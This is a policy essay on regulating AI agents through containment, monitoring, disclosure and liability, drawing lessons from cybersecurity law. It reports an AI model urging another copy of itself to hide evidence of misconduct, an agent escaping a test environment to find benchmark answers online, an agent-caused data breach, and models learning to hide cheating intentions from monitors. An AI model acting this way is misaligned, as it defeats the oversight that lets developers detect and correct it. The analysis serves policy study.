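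Nobody knows how to train an agent so that it reliably behaves well. METR reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. A law requiring agents to be honest would therefore demand something developers don't know how to deliver, as would a law requiring monitors to have no flaws. Containment is easier to write into law. A developer can run tests in an isolated environment, block connections the task doesn't need, keep records of what agents do, and require a person's approval for risky steps.

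It might also be worth barring developers from penalising a model during training for reasoning that reveals an intention to cheat. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model penalised in this way may learn to leave the intention out and cheat anyway. METR credited OpenAI with avoiding this practice, monitoring its internal agents extensively and sharing its findings. A legislator could require all three, though an inspector would need access to the training process to check the first.

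Success would be hard to measure, as it is with data breaches, because only detected cases can be counted. Suppose one model misbehaves 100 times and the developer detects 80 cases, while its successor misbehaves 120 times but hides it better, so the developer detects only 60. The successor would look safer even though it misbehaved more. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection.

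Outsiders therefore have to examine the monitoring as well as the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an early attempt at this, covering agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. METR has also investigated how the agents reasoned and collaborated in the Hugging Face incident. Both the report and the investigation depended on the companies' cooperation.

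Developers can stop their own agents immediately, but only if they know something is wrong. OpenAI took 54 days to document the Medicare breach, and a monitoring rule would probably do more to shorten that delay than a rule on the model itself.

Displacement matters less with AI agents than with theft. A criminal who can't get into one system looks for another, but if one company stops its agent from breaking into a website, another company's agent is no more likely to do it. Customers might still switch to less restricted agents if safe ones can do much less. Developers outside the law's reach also have this problem. In August, for example, K3 escaped a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online.

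### What to require first

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director at the White House, and the technology adviser Afua Bruce favour acting early. In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* (2025), they argue that constraints led engineers to better designs. Their main example is "zero trust", which treats every request for access, including those from inside the network, as untrusted until the system has verified it. They credit government guidance, purchasing rules and industry standards with spreading this approach. They want a federal baseline for AI that states can build on.

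Their examples support regulation in general better than they support design mandates. The federal law they cite required agencies to manage risk by assessing and monitoring their own systems, and California's breach law required notification. They also argue that rules didn't stifle innovation, which doesn't show that rules reduced incidents.

The best argument for early mandates is that retrofitting is expensive. Venture in Security compares insecure software to buildings in earthquake zones. About 30 years after California adopted seismic standards, its hospitals were still asking for more time to meet them. The internet's core systems are similarly hard to replace because so many organisations depend on them. This argument applies more to the products built around AI models than to the models themselves, which developers replace every few months. If thousands of companies give agents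 free access to email and bank accounts, that access will be much harder to take away later. A limit on what an agent may do after reading outside text is therefore a better candidate for an early mandate than a rule about how to train models.

Others would start with disclosure and risk management because nobody yet knows what to mandate. AEI makes this argument for transparency laws. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the vulnerability-reporting company HackerOne, takes a similar position in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulation of AI and Cybersecurity*. She warns that regulations can take years to write and that the technology may make them irrelevant by then. She favours baseline standards, continuous testing and programmes that invite outsiders to report problems, including unintended behaviour by AI. HackerOne would gain business from some of these measures, but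 they suit a problem like prompt injection, which David C says companies have to manage as a continuing risk.

The record of risk-management duties is a warning for this camp. When American officials audited healthcare organisations, only 14% were substantially meeting a risk-analysis duty that had applied for a decade. Such duties also help legislators write better rules later only if the reports contain enough detail. The public version of METR's assessment left out most of the important evidence, so reports to a regulator would have to contain more. Britain took six years to move from a voluntary code for connected devices to a binding law, and AI models change much faster than such devices.

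Under liability, regulators don't have to specify a remedy. A developer that has to pay for the harm its models cause can choose its own precautions, and it knows more about its models than any regulator does. Liability is most attractive where the other approaches are weakest, as with an agent's behaviour. Chip cards in American shops are an encouraging precedent, because the card networks spread them by changing who paid for fraud. Liability would have been simple to apply to the Medicare breach, since OpenAI identified its own agent and the Australian government could have billed the company for the investigation.

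Liability works worse for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage, which is an expected $500 million a year. If the developer could pay at most $500 billion, its own expected loss is only $50 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend $100 million a year removing the risk. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal such a risk, so that developers pay for it before a catastrophe. Legislators could also require insurance, although insurers have little data for pricing rare disasters.

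Moore's worry that liability would discourage volunteers who write free software also applies to open models, whose developers can't control what users do with them. Liability also depends on tracing the harm to someone. If criminals use a stolen or downloaded model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never learn which one.
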